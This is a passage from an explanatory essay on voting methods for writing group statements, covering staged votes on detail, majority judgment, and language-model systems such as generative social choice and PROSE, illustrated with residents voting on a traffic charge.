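A group could first vote on a position, then have the generator write versions of the winning position at different levels of detail, and vote again. Each vote would involve only one scale, so members' preferences would be more likely to be single-peaked. There seems to be no published test of this procedure for group statements.

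It has a flaw, because people who lose the first vote can use the second to weaken the result. Suppose the nine residents have these preferences.

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Charge £5 on weekdays | Charge where appropriate | Don't charge |
| 4 | Don't charge | Charge where appropriate | Charge £5 on weekdays |
| 1 | Charge where appropriate | Charge £5 on weekdays | Don't charge |

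In the first vote, the residents vote 5 to 4 for a charge. In the second, the four opponents back "Charge where appropriate" because the council might decide that no charge is appropriate. The ninth resident votes with them, and they win 5 to 4. The same vague statement would have won a single Condorcet vote on all three statements.

It may work better to reverse the order, so that the residents settle the level of detail before they know which side will win. Both camps may then want a firm statement of their own view, in which case detail wins by 8 to 1 and the £5 charge then beats no charge by 5 to 4. This depends on the charge's opponents thinking they have a chance, because if they expect to lose, they should vote for vagueness. Even if detail wins, five of the nine residents would prefer "Charge where appropriate" to the text the group sends, so Miller's warning about deciding issues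 one at a time applies to detail as well.

### Grading instead of ranking

Under majority judgment, the method that Balinski and Laraki tested at Orsay, voters grade every option in words, and the option with the highest median grade wins. If two options have the same median grade, the tie is broken by comparing the shares of voters who graded each option above and below that median. If the largest of these four shares is above the median, that option wins, and if it is below, that option loses.

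In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) argue against majority rule even when there are only two options, mainly because it ignores how strongly people feel. This example with nine residents illustrates the problem.

| Residents | "Charge cars £5" | "Manage traffic fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | Poor |
| 1 | Good | Excellent |
| 2 | Fair | Good |
| 2 | Poor | Fair |

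The vague statement wins a majority vote by 5 to 4, even though the £5 charge has more grades of Excellent, more of Good or better, and more of Fair or better. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox. Majority judgment elects the £5 charge because its median grade is Good, while the vague statement's is Fair.

A poll of 737 voters before the French presidential election of 2012 shows how the paradox could arise. François Hollande's grades were better than Nicolas Sarkozy's at every level, but the same totals could have come from ballots on which about 60 per cent of voters slightly preferred Sarkozy. On the actual ballots, Hollande won the head-to-head comparison with 51.6 per cent.

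Critics mainly object that majority judgment isn't Condorcet-consistent. In the example, five residents could complain that they preferred the other statement. Balinski and Laraki reply that their rule agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs, if there are many voters and no ties. A pair is polarised if, of any two voters, the one who grades one option higher never grades the other option higher too. They prove that, among methods meeting their other conditions, only majority judgment agrees with majority rule in this way. They think majority rule makes the most sense on such pairs because no consensus is possible.

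Another objection, which Balinski and Laraki attribute to the political scientist Jack Nagel, is that grades tempt people to exaggerate. No single resident in the example could change the result by misreporting her grades. But if all five who prefer the vague statement grade it Excellent and the £5 charge Poor, the vague statement wins. Balinski and Laraki regard this as tolerable, because widespread exaggeration can at worst restore the majority's choice. They also say that voters haven't exaggerated much in practice. Members of a residents' association might exaggerate more if they know each other's views.

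Majority judgment doesn't favour definite statements as such. If all nine residents grade a vague text Fair, it beats a £5 charge that four grade Excellent and five grade Poor. Its advantage is that grades have a meaning of their own, so a group could refuse to send anything with a median below Good. Balinski and Laraki also insist that the ballot ask a precise question, so residents could grade how useful each statement would be to the council, not just how far they agree with it.

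### Publishing several sharp statements

Some vagueness comes from requiring one text to suit everybody. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement when they introduced generative social choice, a method in which a language model writes a set of statements, each representing an equal share of the group.

Suppose the nine residents in the first traffic vote may send three statements, so each should represent three people. The system looks for the statement that any group of three rates most highly, judging each group by its lowest rating. "Charge cars £10" qualifies, so the system assigns three of its four supporters to it and sets them aside. "Don't charge cars" then represents three of the four residents who want no charge. One member of each camp and the resident who wants £5 remain, and a £5 charge is the natural statement for those three.

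The method aims for a guarantee called balanced justified representation, which holds if people can be assigned to the statements in equal numbers without leaving any group with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if it is big enough to deserve its own statement and all its members rate the same other possible statement at or above a given level, but rate their assigned statements below that level. In the example, a complaint would need three residents, and only two are assigned to a statement that isn't their favourite.

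The choice of guarantee affects how specific the statements are. Suppose two residents may send two statements. Each has a detailed text that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate each of two general texts 2. Some well-known fairness criteria add up each person's ratings for all the statements sent, so they favour the two general texts, which give each resident 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation counts only the statement assigned to each person, so it requires the two detailed texts. Fish and colleagues rejected the additive approach because it would lead to "vague, inoffensive statements".

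The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. GPT-4o wrote five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans, and a new sample of 100 people rated them. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Three statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Just asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two ratings.

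### Dividing a word limit

Boehmer and colleagues replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), a group with a tenth of the people controls a tenth of the words. If 80 people share a limit of 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. This stops a view held by one person in ten from taking up as much space as the view of the other nine.

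PROSE works as follows:

1. It sets the required rating at the top of the scale.
2. It asks a language model for statements, within various lengths, that as many people as possible would rate at that level.
3. It predicts who would do so. If a statement has enough supporters to cover its length, PROSE publishes it and sets aside the number of supporters needed to pay for it.
4. When no statement has enough supporters, it lowers the required rating by one point and tries again, until every person has a statement.

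Boehmer and colleagues also prove how much the model's errors can weaken the guarantee. If the model's predicted ratings are wrong by at most one point, a group's statements can fall short by two points more than the exact guarantee allows. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group may need to be twice as large to be sure of representation.

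Researchers compared PROSE with other methods on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green. They used a separate GPT-4o prompt to predict how each person would rate their assigned statement from 1 to 6.

| Opinions | PROSE | Sort people into clusters, then write for each | One prompt with all opinions | Five statements of any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill, all ratings | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 3.05 |
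| Contraceptive pill, high, middle and low ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.76 |

PROSE had the highest average every time, although its lead over the five longer statements on the obesity drug could be due to chance. Those five statements were typically two to three times as long in total as PROSE's, so extra words didn't make up for a poor division of the group. PROSE also left fewer groups with a valid complaint. Between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements the researchers sampled exposed such a group under PROSE, compared with 13 to 68 per cent under the other methods.

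PROSE's averages are still close to 3.5, the middle of the scale, and a model, not the people who wrote the opinions, gave the ratings. PROSE was also slow, taking 31 to 65 minutes per dataset, though faster models should reduce that.

A council that receives a set of statements, such as "Charge cars £10", "Charge cars £5" and "Don't charge cars", still has to choose a policy, just as it would after receiving "Manage traffic fairly". But it can see that the residents disagree and roughly how many hold each view, so it can't claim that all nine support whatever it does. For a consultation, a set may therefore be more useful than a single compromise. A group that has to act on its own statement would still need to choose a single one.
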